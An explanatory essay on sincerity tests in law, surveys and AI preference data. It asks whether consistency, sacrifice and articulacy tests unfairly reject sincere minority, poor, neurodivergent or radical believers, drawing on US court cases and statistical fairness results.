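# Do sincerity tests discount minority, poor, neurodivergent and radical moral believers?

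## What is a sincerity test, and who uses one?

A sincerity test is any procedure that uses evidence about a person to decide whether they hold a view they profess, or how much weight to give that view. Judges run such tests on prisoners who ask for a religious diet. Draft boards ran them on young men who said killing in war was wrong. Survey firms and companies that collect human judgements to train AI systems use software to run them on thousands of questionnaires at once. Critics say all of these procedures misjudge some kinds of sincere people more than others.

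Sincerity here means actually holding the moral or religious view one professes, whether or not the view is true or reasonable. If a man says that it is wrong to eat animals, we can ask whether he is right, whether his view is reasonable given the arguments and what he knows, and whether he actually believes it. People easily confuse these three questions, but a pollster or a judge can find out that he has believed it since he was twelve without deciding whether eating animals is wrong.

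The legal scholar Chapman (2017) borrows a similar distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who separated accuracy (getting things right) from sincerity (saying what one believes). In *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, Chapman imagines a prisoner whose scriptures forbid touching another person's hair trimmings. The prisoner reasons that if he shaves, somebody will have to handle the trimmings, so he must keep his beard. The inference is strange, and nobody else in his religion agrees with it, but if he believes it, he is sincere.

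### Why test at all?

Whether someone sincerely holds a view matters mostly when he can gain something by professing it. A friend who overstates his devotion to recycling does no harm, but a draftee who says he is a pacifist may get to stay at home. A prisoner who says he keeps kosher may get better food, and Chapman notes that some prisoners would prefer the kosher meals for that reason. If someone is going to count views and act on the count, a person can gain influence by professing a stronger view than he holds, or by getting his friends to profess it too.

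A false claim usually harms someone else. If a draft board excuses a man who has no real objection to war, another man serves in his place. False claims also hurt sincere objectors. Suppose that 30 men in a draft pool truly object to war and another 70 falsely say they do. If the board excuses all 100, fewer than a third of the excused men are sincere, and the public may start to doubt the 30 along with the rest. Chapman finds a similar problem in American law, where the government may refuse a religious exemption if it has a strong enough reason. Fear of many false claims can become that reason, and a court may then deny an exemption to a person whose sincerity nobody disputes.

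Chapman also describes what he calls "suspicion creep". A judge who doubts a claimant's sincerity, but believes he may not ask about it, lets the doubt influence another part of the ruling, such as whether the belief counts as religious. The precedent then applies to later claimants, including sincere ones. Chapman concedes that this is hard to demonstrate. His evidence is mostly the tone of particular opinions and common sense, so suspicion creep is best treated as a plausible but unmeasured hazard.

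Some exemptions are granted without a sincerity test. A Kansas statute requires employers to grant religious exemptions from Covid vaccine mandates without inquiring into sincerity, and the state's supreme court upheld it by four votes to two in September 2025, according to the law blog Religion Clause (2025). Legislators can also remove much of the reward for a false claim, as they often have in the United States by requiring conscientious objectors to do alternative service.

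A sincerity test can wrongly treat a sincere view as insincere (false rejection) or an insincere view as sincere (false acceptance).

### Consistency, cost and articulacy

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so testers look for signs they expect a belief to produce. Most of their methods fall into three groups.

A consistency test checks whether a person's statements agree with one another, stay the same over time, or match their conduct. People often use one informally, as when a colleague says that eating meat is wrong, later eats a burger, and is judged not to have meant it. That judgement assumes that belief guides behaviour fairly reliably and that a gap between the two means weak belief, though it might also mean a lapse or a change of mind.

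A recent court case shows how much the quality of such evidence can vary. Andrew Perry, a nursing student in Iowa, asked his university for a religious exemption from a Covid vaccine requirement because, he said, his body was a temple of God. In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of his claim. Legal 500's *IA Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Nursing Student's COVID Vaccine Religious Discrimination* (2026) reports that he had earlier emailed his department, "I personally do not have a problem with the vaccine." The objection was his parents'. That email is very strong evidence of insincerity. The court also counted his vaping and drinking against him, but this is much weaker evidence, since many people believe the body is sacred and still drink alcohol.

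A sacrifice test measures sincerity by what a person has given up, or will give up, for a view. For example, a neighbour might say that flying is wrong because of the climate, and have spent two days on trains to reach her sister's wedding. Most people would believe her sooner than a man who says the same but has never had a reason to fly. Testers assume that people do not make sacrifices for views they do not hold. They also assume, but seldom state, that everyone has roughly as much to give up.

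In an articulacy test, the person has to explain or defend the view in words. For example, a teenager tells her parents that she will no longer go to church because going would be wrong. They ask why, she shrugs, and they put it down to a mood. The parents assume that a person who holds a view has reasons for it and can give them when asked.

Employers also test sincerity. Julie Holland asked her employer, the manufacturer 3M, for a religious exemption from its vaccine policy. According to Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Dismiss Of Worker’s COVID Vax Title VII Claim* (2026), the company objected that her request duplicated text from common online sources, and that she couldn't or wouldn't explain how her beliefs conflicted with the policy or how long she had held them. This is an example of an employer's articulacy test. Holland lost in court, but no court held that she was insincere.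 The judges found no conflict between the policy and the beliefs she described, because she objected to mRNA vaccines but could have had another kind, and her objection to compulsion did not extend to a mandatory flu shot.

### United States v. Ballard

The American rule goes back to a fraud prosecution. Guy Ballard, his wife Edna and their son Donald led the "I Am" movement, which sold books and phonograph records and collected money by post. Guy had died by the time the case reached trial. Prosecutors charged Edna, Donald and others with mail fraud and listed eighteen of their claims as false. These included claims that a divine being called Saint Germain had chosen the Ballards as messengers, and that they had healed hundreds of people, some with incurable diseases. After each claim, the prosecutors added that the defendants "well knew" it was false.

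With the agreement of both sides, the trial judge did not ask the jury to decide whether Saint Germain had spoken to the Ballards. He told the jurors that it was not their concern whether Jesus had really appeared and dictated some of the movement's writings. They had to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed it. The jury should acquit if they did, and convict if they had made it up to get money. The jury convicted them.

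An appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that the prosecutors had charged a scheme of false statements and so had to prove that at least some of the statements were false. In April 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that the First Amendment bars juries from trying the truth of a religious doctrine. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," he wrote. He argued mainly that if one jury could try the Ballards' visions, another could try the miracles of the New Testament, and believers could go to prison because jurors in a hostile place found their faith false.

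So the courts may not ask whether a religious belief is true. The opinion is less explicit than people tend to assume about whether they may ask if it is sincere. The Ballards had argued all along that the judge should have kept both questions from the jury, but the majority did not rule on that argument and sent the remaining issues back to the appeals court. Chapman reads the ruling as strongly implying that sincerity may be tried, because the majority declined to adopt Justice Robert Jackson's position. Jackson wanted to end such prosecutions altogether and doubted that anyone can separate what a person believes from what is believable. Three other dissenters, led by Chief Justice Harlan Stone, regarded a state of mind as a fact that a person could lie about like any other, and would have restored the convictions.

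The case on which the American sincerity test rests came back to the Supreme Court in 1946. The Court threw out the indictment because the trial court had kept women off the grand jury, so no conviction stood.

Later courts have treated the two-part rule as settled, though with some discomfort. In a 2014 argument over contraceptive insurance, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the sincerity inquiry "the most dangerous piece" of a religious claim. A year later, the court unanimously put the burden of showing a sincere religious belief on the person asking for the exemption.

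### Who runs these tests

Courts apply the Ballard rule when prisoners, employees, asylum seekers and others make claims that depend on their religion. Sometimes a jury decides whether a claimant is sincere. In September 2026, jurors in Massachusetts found that a hospital compliance officer had failed to show a sincere religious belief against vaccination (Muyskens, 2026, *UMass Hospital Co. Beats Ex-VP's COVID Vaccine Firing Claim*).

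In workplace cases, the employer usually judges sincerity before any court does. *Section 12* (2021), a chapter of the compliance manual of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, says that an employer should ordinarily assume a request rests on a sincere belief and may ask for more information only with an objective basis for doubt. Grounds for doubt include behavior markedly inconsistent with the belief, a request for a benefit that people would want for secular reasons, and suspicious timing, though none of these is decisive alone.

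Conscription boards had less room to be generous, because each exemption sent someone else to the army. American boards used questionnaires and interviews. A Jehovah's Witness named Witmer claimed to be a conscientious objector and, in the same questionnaire, promised to raise his farm's output for the war effort. He later said that even noncombatant service would make him responsible for the fighting. The board refused to exempt him, and in 1955 the Supreme Court let the refusal stand. Chapman thinks the board could reasonably have either granted or refused the exemption.

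Survey researchers rarely meet the people they test. They ask the same question twice in different words, or include a question with only one sensible answer, and drop respondents who fail. They are usually trying to catch careless or joking answers more than lies. These checks are still sincerity filters, which are sincerity tests that someone applies by rule or by software to many responses at once.

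The Ballard rule limits only what American government bodies may do with religious belief. A private polling company or AI developer breaks no similar rule if it discards an answer for looking absurd.

### Preference data and value weighting

AI developers use sincerity filters on preference data, which consists of people's ratings of AI outputs or choices between them. Typically, these people, called annotators, read a question and two answers from an AI system and pick the better answer. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices, trains a second model to predict them, and then adjusts the AI system so that its answers score well with the second model. Other developers train the system on the choices directly, but in both cases the annotators' choices shape how it behaves.

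Annotators disagree, and their disagreements on moral questions may never be resolved. Someone therefore has to decide how much influence each moral view gets when the views are combined into one decision or one system's behaviour. This is called value weighting, and giving every annotator the same weight is one way to do it.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to a request for a lamb recipe, and 10 prefer the reply that raises a moral objection to killing lambs. If all annotators are weighted equally, that view has a 10 percent share. If the developer suspects that the 10 are not serious and counts each at half, the share falls to 5 out of 95, or about 5.3 percent. If a filter removes them, the share is zero, and nobody who looks at the cleaned data will know that anyone held the view.

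A developer who wants a system to reflect what people value has a fair reason to discount insincere answers. Annotators paid per task have a reason to click quickly without reading, and some guess what the client would like to hear. An organised group could sign up together and push a position that few of its members hold, to tilt a system that millions of people use. The developer's reason is the same as the draft board's, since influence that goes to pretenders leaves less for others.

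The developer has less evidence than the draft board, which had a questionnaire and an interview. The developer may have only a few clicks, the time between them and perhaps a typed sentence, so a rare conviction can look very much like an accidental click.

Critics of sincerity tests worry about four groups. The first is members of minority religions, whose practices a judge or employer may not recognise as devotion. The religion scholar McCrary writes in *The Supreme Court and the Strange Politics of the “Sincere Believer”* that American draft exemptions went far more often to white, middle-class Protestants than to anyone else, though the essay gives no approval rates. The second is people with little money, who are at risk from cost tests because they may have nothing to spare that a tester would notice. The third is people who may do badly when they have to explain themselves on demand,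 including neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, and people who are not good with words. The fourth is moral outliers, whose sincere moral views are far from those of most people around them. They have to convince a tester who may find it hard to imagine anyone holding such views.

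## When does a sincerity test treat a group unfairly?

A sincerity test can be bad without being unfair to any group. If a draft board decided every case by tossing a coin, it would refuse about half of all sincere objectors, but it would refuse sincere Quakers and sincere Catholics at the same rate. Critics of sincerity tests usually make the narrower complaint that sincere people in some groups fail more often than sincere people in others.

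Checking whether a sincerity test treats a group unfairly requires two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of sincere people who fail the test, and the false acceptance rate is the share of insincere people who pass it. Two groups can have the same false acceptance rate but very different false rejection rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a survey firm runs the same sincerity filter on two groups, A and B, each with 900 sincere people and 100 insincere people. In both groups, 20 percent of the insincere people pass. Among the sincere people, 90 percent pass in group A but only 70 percent pass in group B. These figures are invented for illustration.

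In group A, 810 sincere and 20 insincere people pass, a pass rate of 83 percent. In group B, 630 sincere and 20 insincere people pass, a pass rate of 65 percent.

Of the 170 people in group A who fail the test, 90 (53 percent) are sincere. Of the 350 in group B who fail, 270 (77 percent) are sincere. So if all we know about someone in group B is that they failed, they are probably sincere.

Even in group A, a person who fails is slightly more likely to be sincere than insincere. The filter makes 110 mistakes there (90 false rejections and 20 false acceptances), compared with 100 if everyone passed. The same filter would be much more useful to a draft board facing 30 true objectors and 70 pretenders. The board would make about 17 mistakes using the filter, compared with 70 if it excused everyone.

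The filter also shifts influence from group B to group A. If group B makes up a tenth of a population of 10,000, then 7,470 people from group A and 650 from group B pass. Group B's share of the combined weight falls from 10 percent to 8.0 percent, a loss of one fifth, even though its members are just as sincere as group A's.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The firm used one cutoff for everybody, but a uniform rule has a disparate impact if it burdens one group more, whatever its author intended. If the firm had deliberately set a stricter cutoff for group B, American employment lawyers would call it disparate treatment. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that term as treating someone less favourably on purpose because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion.

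The classic case is the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments reserved for white workers. On the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began to require new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In a separate case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

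A lower court found that the company had not meant to discriminate, and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court struck them down without disputing that finding. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements did, and white employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily. Burger added that intelligence "must have the means of articulation to manifest itself fairly" in a test, and the same could be said of belief.

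Under the Court's ruling, an employer may keep a test that one group fails more often if the test measures what the job requires. Under the current statute, the plaintiff first identifies a practice that causes a disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

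The federal government has turned against this kind of claim. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In October the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw much of its guidance on employment tests, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Neither step changes the statute, so workers can still sue. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the rules also cover religion, but that lawyers seldom use them in religion cases. The statute concerns employment, so it gives no guidance to a draft board.

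The order of the questions in Griggs carries over: first whether the test burdens one group more, and then, if so, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. For a sincerity test, the second question is whether the sign the tester looks for, such as a fluent explanation, indicates belief equally well in both groups.

### Where a gap can come from

Group B's members might show their beliefs in ways the tester does not look for. Cohen, Siegel and Rozin (2003), in *Faith versus practice*, asked Jews and Protestants what makes a person religious. The two groups gave practice equal weight, but Protestants gave belief more weight than Jews did. Among the Jewish participants, practice predicted how religious they considered themselves, but belief and knowledge of Judaism did not. An official who tests sincerity by asking about doctrine might therefore fail a devout Jew who expresses his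 devotion through practice. The researchers did not study officials, so their findings are evidence only that officials could make this mistake.

Group B's evidence may also be noisier, so that the tester learns less from it about what a person believes. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as a form of statistical discrimination. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain asked why two equally productive groups of workers might earn different wages. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), they defined group-level discrimination as a gap in average wages between groups that are equally productive but give employers different signals of their productivity.

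A judge who knows that interviews with group B are unreliable will give them less weight and rely more on what she already believed. If she began by doubting most claimants, even a good interview will not change her mind. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports that a judge who reasons this way and selects fewer than half of the candidates will select too few from the group whose assessments are less reliable. If the judge began by believing most claimants, unreliable interviews could help group B, because a bad interview would not count for much either.

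Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, get a similar result from a model in which applicants can make an effort to look qualified, and a judge with no evidence would refuse them all. The judge approves fewer applicants from the noisier group. Si and Zhou suggest that people with language barriers, or with little money to prepare, tend to be in this group. They also find that making an already precise test more precise can lead to worse decisions, because more unqualified people then find it worthwhile to fake. If a draft board reliably excused everyone who gave certain answers, more pretenders would learn those answers.

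Finally, the judge might be more suspicious of group B and demand stronger evidence from its members. If she does so because of who they are, that is disparate treatment, even if the written rule is the same for everybody. *The Substantial Burden Puzzle*, a law review article, argues that courts tend to favour majority religions because people know and respect their practices more. The article is about how courts measure burdens on religion, but a judge who finds a practice strange might also doubt that anyone believes in it.

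### Fairness criteria that conflict

There are several ways to say what equal treatment of groups A and B would be. These criteria are the most relevant:

- Equal pass rates: the same share of each group passes. The example fails this criterion, at 83 and 65 percent.
- Equal false rejection: sincere people are equally likely to fail in both groups. The example fails this too, at 10 and 30 percent.
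- Equal meaning of a pass: people who pass are equally likely to be sincere in both groups. Here the example does well. In group A, 810 of the 830 people who pass are sincere (97.6 percent), and in group B, 630 of 650 are (96.9 percent).

An auditor who looked only at the people who passed would find almost nothing wrong, even though 270 sincere people in group B failed.

A dispute over criminal justice software made these criteria famous. American courts use a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of those who received it went on to reoffend.

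Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. When these shares, called base rates, differ, a label cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also have equal error rates, unless it is perfect. Her proof is a short piece of algebra. In the terms of a sincerity test, let p be the share of a group that is sincere, and m the share of its passers who are sincere. Then:

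false acceptance rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m)/m × (1 − false rejection rate)

The equation follows from counting the people who pass. Sincere passers make up p × (1 − false rejection rate) of the group, and insincere passers make up (1 − p) × false acceptance rate. The ratio of insincere to sincere passers is (1 − m)/m. If two groups have the same m and the same false rejection rate but a different p, their false acceptance rates must differ.

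Suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 people in group B were sincere, and that the filter had the same error rates as in group A. Then 540 sincere and 80 insincere people would pass, so only 87 percent of those who passed would be sincere, compared with 98 percent in group A. To make passing equally strong evidence of sincerity in both groups without rejecting more sincere people, the firm would have to cut the false acceptance rate in group B from 20 percent to about 3 percent. To match group A's pass rate instead, it would have to pass 830 people in group B, at least 230 of whom would be insincere.

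In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for probability scores. They set three conditions: a score of 70 percent should mean a 70 percent chance in each group, people who have the property being predicted should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

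Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of three criteria: equal rates, equal errors and equal meaning. Equal meaning here applies to every score, including low ones. They also proved that no finite list of criteria can certify that a procedure is fair, because a procedure can meet every criterion on the list while the groups still differ in some way the list leaves out.

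These theorems do not excuse the gap in the worked example, because both groups there are 90 percent sincere and the criteria are compatible when base rates are equal. A tester who uses the theorems as a defence has to show that group B really is less sincere. But the criteria can also be met in useless ways, such as by failing more of the sincere people in group A until they do as badly as those in group B.

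Which criterion should come first depends on what the test is for, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues about prediction in general. If a sincere person who fails loses an exemption or a say, equal false rejection comes closest to the critics' complaint. It is also hard to check, because comparing error rates requires reliable knowledge of the right answers, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes. For a sincerity test, that means knowing who was sincere, which comparing pass rates does not require.

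### Could group B just be less sincere?

Defenders of a test can reply that one group passes less often because fewer of its members mean what they say. This is plausible, since some groups have more to gain from false claims or have organisers who encourage them.

In *Religion as Disobedience*, the legal scholar Xiao Wang (2023) studied religious claims in American courts, where plaintiffs must show that they are sincere before courts apply their most demanding review to the government's rule. Wang reports that courts were almost 800 percent more likely to find a plaintiff insincere if the plaintiff had no lawyer. Perhaps sincere people without lawyers present themselves badly. But lawyers may also turn away clients they do not believe, which would leave more pretenders among the plaintiffs without lawyers. We cannot work out from the size of the difference how much each explanation contributes,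 so it is hard to know whether the test treats plaintiffs without lawyers unfairly.

The worked example has the same ambiguity. Suppose an analyst knows only the pass rates, 83 and 65 percent. If the filter were equally accurate for both groups, but only 64 percent of group B were sincere, group B's pass rate would still be 65 percent. The table compares this possibility with the three sources of unfair disparity, again with invented figures.

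| Situation | Share sincere | Sincere who pass | Insincere who pass | All who pass | Passers who are sincere | Failers who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 83% | 97.6% | 53% |
| Group B shows belief differently | 90% | 70% | 20% | 65% | 96.9% | 77% |
| Group B's evidence is noisier | 90% | 70% | 40% | 67% | 94.0% | 82% |
| The tester sets group B a higher bar | 90% | 70% | 5% | 63.5% | 99.2% | 74% |
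| Group B is less sincere | 64% | 90% | 20% | 65% | 88.9% | 18% |

Group B's pass rate is nearly the same in every row, but the share of sincere people among those who fail (last column) varies widely. It is about a fifth if group B is less sincere, and about three quarters or more in the other cases. The best evidence would therefore come from following up the people who failed.

Economists who study lending can test for discrimination by looking at how often approved borrowers repay. If a bank approves Black applicants less often than white applicants, and the Black borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably set them a higher bar. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that these two signs together are conclusive evidence of discrimination under an assumption that should hold when the groups are about equally hard to judge. They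 applied the method to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

Critics of sincerity tests often dispute that assumption, saying that some groups are harder to read. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show why the assumption matters with a hypothetical example. Police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39 and 44 percent of those they search. These figures could arise if police search red drivers on weaker suspicion, or if they search blue drivers on weaker suspicion but guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart. The method would also miss the cases in the table where group B shows belief differently or has noisier evidence, though it would catch the higher bar, where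 group B's passers are more sincere than group A's.

Analysts can also go wrong by comparing only people who seem alike. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that adjusting for too few or too many differences can distort an estimate. Comparing only claimants whose written statements were equally polished might make the gap in success rates between people with and without lawyers disappear. But if sincere people were losing because their statements lacked polish, this comparison would hide the problem.

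Researchers have no equivalent of a bank's repayment records to show who was sincere, so they need indirect evidence. They can check what people said before they had anything to gain, or whether they kept to the view after the reward was gone. They can also ask volunteers to profess views they do not hold, mix them with people who do hold them, and see whom the tester rejects. To find out whether a tester is more suspicious of one group than another, they can submit the same statement twice and change only the group it appears to come from. This last experiment would miss unfair treatment of a group whose sincere members tend to write different statements from other people's.

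### Groups of people and groups of views

Some of the groups that critics worry about share a background or condition, such as poverty or autism. Others share a view, such as that killing insects is wrong. A filter creates a demographic disparity if it rejects sincere poor people more often than sincere rich people, and a viewpoint disparity if it rejects sincere objectors to killing insects more often than sincere people who don't object to it. Religion can involve both, since a church's members may share a background as well as beliefs.

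Either disparity can occur without the other. If groups A and B in the worked example hold the same mix of views, and the filter rejects every view at the same rate, group B can lose a fifth of its weight without changing the overall result. Its sincere members still have a complaint, because the firm threw out their answers. Conversely, a filter could remove everyone who objects to killing insects and still pass equal shares of rich and poor people, or of autistic and non-autistic people, so an auditor who checked only demographic groups would find no fault with it.

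Viewpoint disparities are also harder to measure. A researcher can find out someone's income without knowing whether they are sincere, but she can only count the people who profess a view. Whether they hold it is what she is trying to find out.

The base rate of sincere answers is also likely to differ between views, especially when one view is rare. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question about whether killing insects is wrong. Ten sincerely say yes, 970 sincerely say no, and 20 click at random, with ten landing on each answer. Half of the 20 people who said yes mean it, compared with 99 percent of those who said no. Random clicks make up a much larger share of the yes answers because so few people hold that view, not because those who hold it are less honest. A developer who wants a pass to indicate the same likelihood of sincerity for both answers will usually have to demand more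 evidence from people who said yes, including the ten who meant it.

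## Do consistency tests count irregular belief as false belief?

People usually act on what they believe, so a large gap between a person's words and conduct is evidence of insincerity. Consistency tests look for such gaps. They are also practical, because a strict diet is harder to fake for a year than a statement on a form, and a tester can compare words with conduct without judging whether the belief is true.

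Judge Harvie Wilkinson defended such a test in a 2006 dissent, which *Religious Sincerity and Imperfection* (Brady, 2011) discusses at length. A Virginia prison served special meals to Muslims during Ramadan and removed anyone caught eating in the daytime from the meal program. Other judges on the appeals court objected to the policy, but Wilkinson called the prisoners' own practice "the most reliable indicator possible" of sincerity.

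How much a lapse proves depends on how often sincere people lapse too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 prisoners are on a religious diet and 900 are sincere. In a given month, 30 percent of the sincere prisoners and 90 percent of the pretenders break the diet. After one month, 270 sincere prisoners and 90 pretenders have lapsed, so an official who removes everyone who lapsed will remove three sincere people for every pretender. If he waits until a prisoner has lapsed three months in a row, he will remove about 24 sincere prisoners and 73 pretenders. This assumes that a lapse in one month does not make another more likely. In practice it probably does, so he would remove more sincere prisoners than that, but a long pattern is still much better evidence than a single lapse.

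### Why sincere people act against their beliefs

One reason is weakness of will. A smoker can be certain that he should quit and still light a cigarette. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people can judge something to be good and not even want to pursue it, and that tiredness, illness or despair could do this to anyone. For example, a woman who campaigned against factory farming for years might become depressed and stop going to meetings. She may believe exactly what she did before, but a tester who looks at her attendance will conclude that she lost interest.

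In other cases, there may be no clear answer about what the person believes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a bundle of tendencies to say, feel and do certain things, and a person can have some of them without the rest. He calls this in-between belief. In one of his examples, a woman argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. A pass-or-fail test has to classify her as either a believer or a non-believer. If Schwitzgebel is right, neither verdict is quite a mistake, so critics should not count every rejection of an in-between believer as a false rejection.

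People also change their minds. Paula Hobbie had worked in a jewelry store for more than two years when she became a Seventh-day Adventist and refused to work on Saturdays. She lost her job, and Florida denied her unemployment benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her in 1987 and, as Brady recounts, treated the timing of her conversion as immaterial. In a later case, a medical student who had accepted an army scholarship asked for an exemption as a conscientious objector shortly before she was due to report for duty. An appeals court upheld her exemption because enough time had passed for her beliefs to form. But a pretender would also claim to have changed his mind, so a tester has to look for signs of the change from before he had anything to gain by it.

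Finally, a tester may judge people by the wrong standard. In the 1990s, families in Boca Raton, Florida, put upright crosses, statues and Stars of David on graves in a city cemetery that allowed only flat markers. In Warner v. Boca Raton, a federal judge ruled against them, reasoning that the upright markers were a personal preference and not required by their religions. Winnifred Sullivan, a scholar of religion who testified for the families, argued in a later book about the case that people learn practices like these more from relatives and neighbours than from clergy or texts. A test that checks conduct against official doctrine would misjudge these families, though the judge did not call them insincere.

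### Thomas v. Review Board

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at the Blaw-Knox foundry in Indiana. On his job application he had named his religion and listed Bible study as a hobby. After about a year, the company closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. He checked the notice board for other openings, but all the remaining departments made weapons. He asked for a layoff, and when the company refused, he quit.

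Thomas applied for unemployment benefits and went to the hearing without a lawyer. He testified that his religion did not allow him to help make weapons. But he also said he would be willing to make raw steel for a company that might sell it to a tank manufacturer. He had asked a friend at work, another Jehovah's Witness, who told him the turret work was not "unscriptural". Thomas thought his friend's reading of their principles was too lax.

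The hearing officer found that Thomas had quit because of his religious convictions, but denied him benefits because state law required a job-related reason for quitting. The Indiana Supreme Court also ruled against him, three to two. It pointed out that he was "struggling" with his beliefs and could not state them precisely. The majority thought his willingness to make steel was inconsistent with his objection to making arms, and concluded that he had made a "personal philosophical choice" rather than a religious one.

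The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981). Chief Justice Burger, who had also written the Griggs opinion, saw no contradiction in Thomas's testimony. Thomas had drawn a line between supplying steel and building a tank, and Burger held that judges had no business calling it unreasonable. He wrote that religious beliefs need not be "acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" to be protected, and that courts should not dissect a belief because the believer is struggling with it or lacks the precision of "a more sophisticated person". He also gave the friend's opinion no weight, since members of a religion often disagree and courts cannot decide which of them has read scripture correctly.

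The opinion does not ban consistency tests, though people sometimes read it that way. Nobody before the Court disputed that Thomas had quit for religious reasons, so the justices did not have to decide what would count as evidence of lying. Burger was writing about beliefs whose contents seem inconsistent. A judge may still compare a claimant's words with his conduct, as the Iowa court did with Andrew Perry's email about the vaccine.

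The opinion does identify a common mistake. The Indiana judges assumed that anyone who objects to making weapons must also object to making the steel, and then blamed Thomas for breaking a rule he never held. A tester is probably more likely to make this mistake with a small religion or an unusual moral view, because he doesn't know which acts its followers object to. The judges also held Thomas's doubts against him, although a man inventing a belief would have had no reason to say he was struggling with it.

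### Prisoners who break their own rules

Homer Reed was a Rastafarian in an Indiana prison that did not allow men's hair to touch their collars. Officials cut several inches off his dreadlocks and punished him when he refused further haircuts. Reed sued and represented himself at trial. The prison's witnesses said that he had been seen eating meat, that his beard was so short he must have shaved, and that his hair was so neat he must have combed it. Rastafarian teaching forbids all three. The prison doctor testified that an unshaven beard would be as long as the hair on Reed's head. The trial judge concluded that Reed was not sincere.

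In *Reed v. Faulkner* (Posner, 1988), the appeals court sent the case back. Richard Posner, writing for the court, accepted that failure to observe a religion is relevant evidence, especially in prison, where an inmate might adopt a religion just to harass the staff. But he thought it improper to treat a lapse as conclusive, and he could not tell whether the trial judge had done so. Some religions make unrealistic demands, he wrote, and others "cater especially to the weak of will". If a prisoner could lose his rights over one lapse, guards and fellow inmates would become religious police. The court did not find that Reed was sincere, and Posner thought his claim might well be weak.

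Posner's remark about demanding religions suggests how a uniform test could have a disparate impact. A Rastafarian who must avoid meat, scissors and combs has more rules to break than a member of a church that requires only weekly attendance. If both are equally devout and guards watch them equally closely, the guards will probably record more lapses by the Rastafarian. A fair tester would have to consider how often sincere members of a religion break the rule in question, which guards are unlikely to know.

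American appeals courts have disagreed about what to do after a lapse. One allowed a federal prison to suspend a Jewish inmate, James Daly, from its kosher program after guards saw him eating non-kosher food three times. It reasoned that the prison had not forced him to break his diet. In the Virginia case, another court ruled that removing a Muslim inmate, Leroy Lovelace, from the Ramadan program substantially burdened his religion, whether or not he had broken the fast. Lovelace may not have broken it, because the guard who accused him later admitted to having been confused.

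Brady thinks both courts should have asked whether the prisoner was sincere. He imagines two prisoners who join the same month-long fast. Saul reads the Bible and goes to services regularly, but one day he trades his religious meal for prime rib. He regrets it at once and asks his religious leader how to make amends. Ananias joined to be with his friends, owns no Bible, and ignores the fast entirely. A policy that removes anyone who lapses treats both men the same way.

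Under Brady's proposal, a prisoner's written statement and testimony would create a presumption of sincerity. Officials who doubted him would have to produce evidence, and a lapse would count only weakly against him. Stronger evidence would include switching back and forth between a kosher diet and Ramadan meals, showing no sign of the belief before asking for the benefit, or waiting a long time to mention it. The prisoner could answer with evidence of his own, such as a chaplain's testimony, but a court could not hold the lack of such a witness against him.

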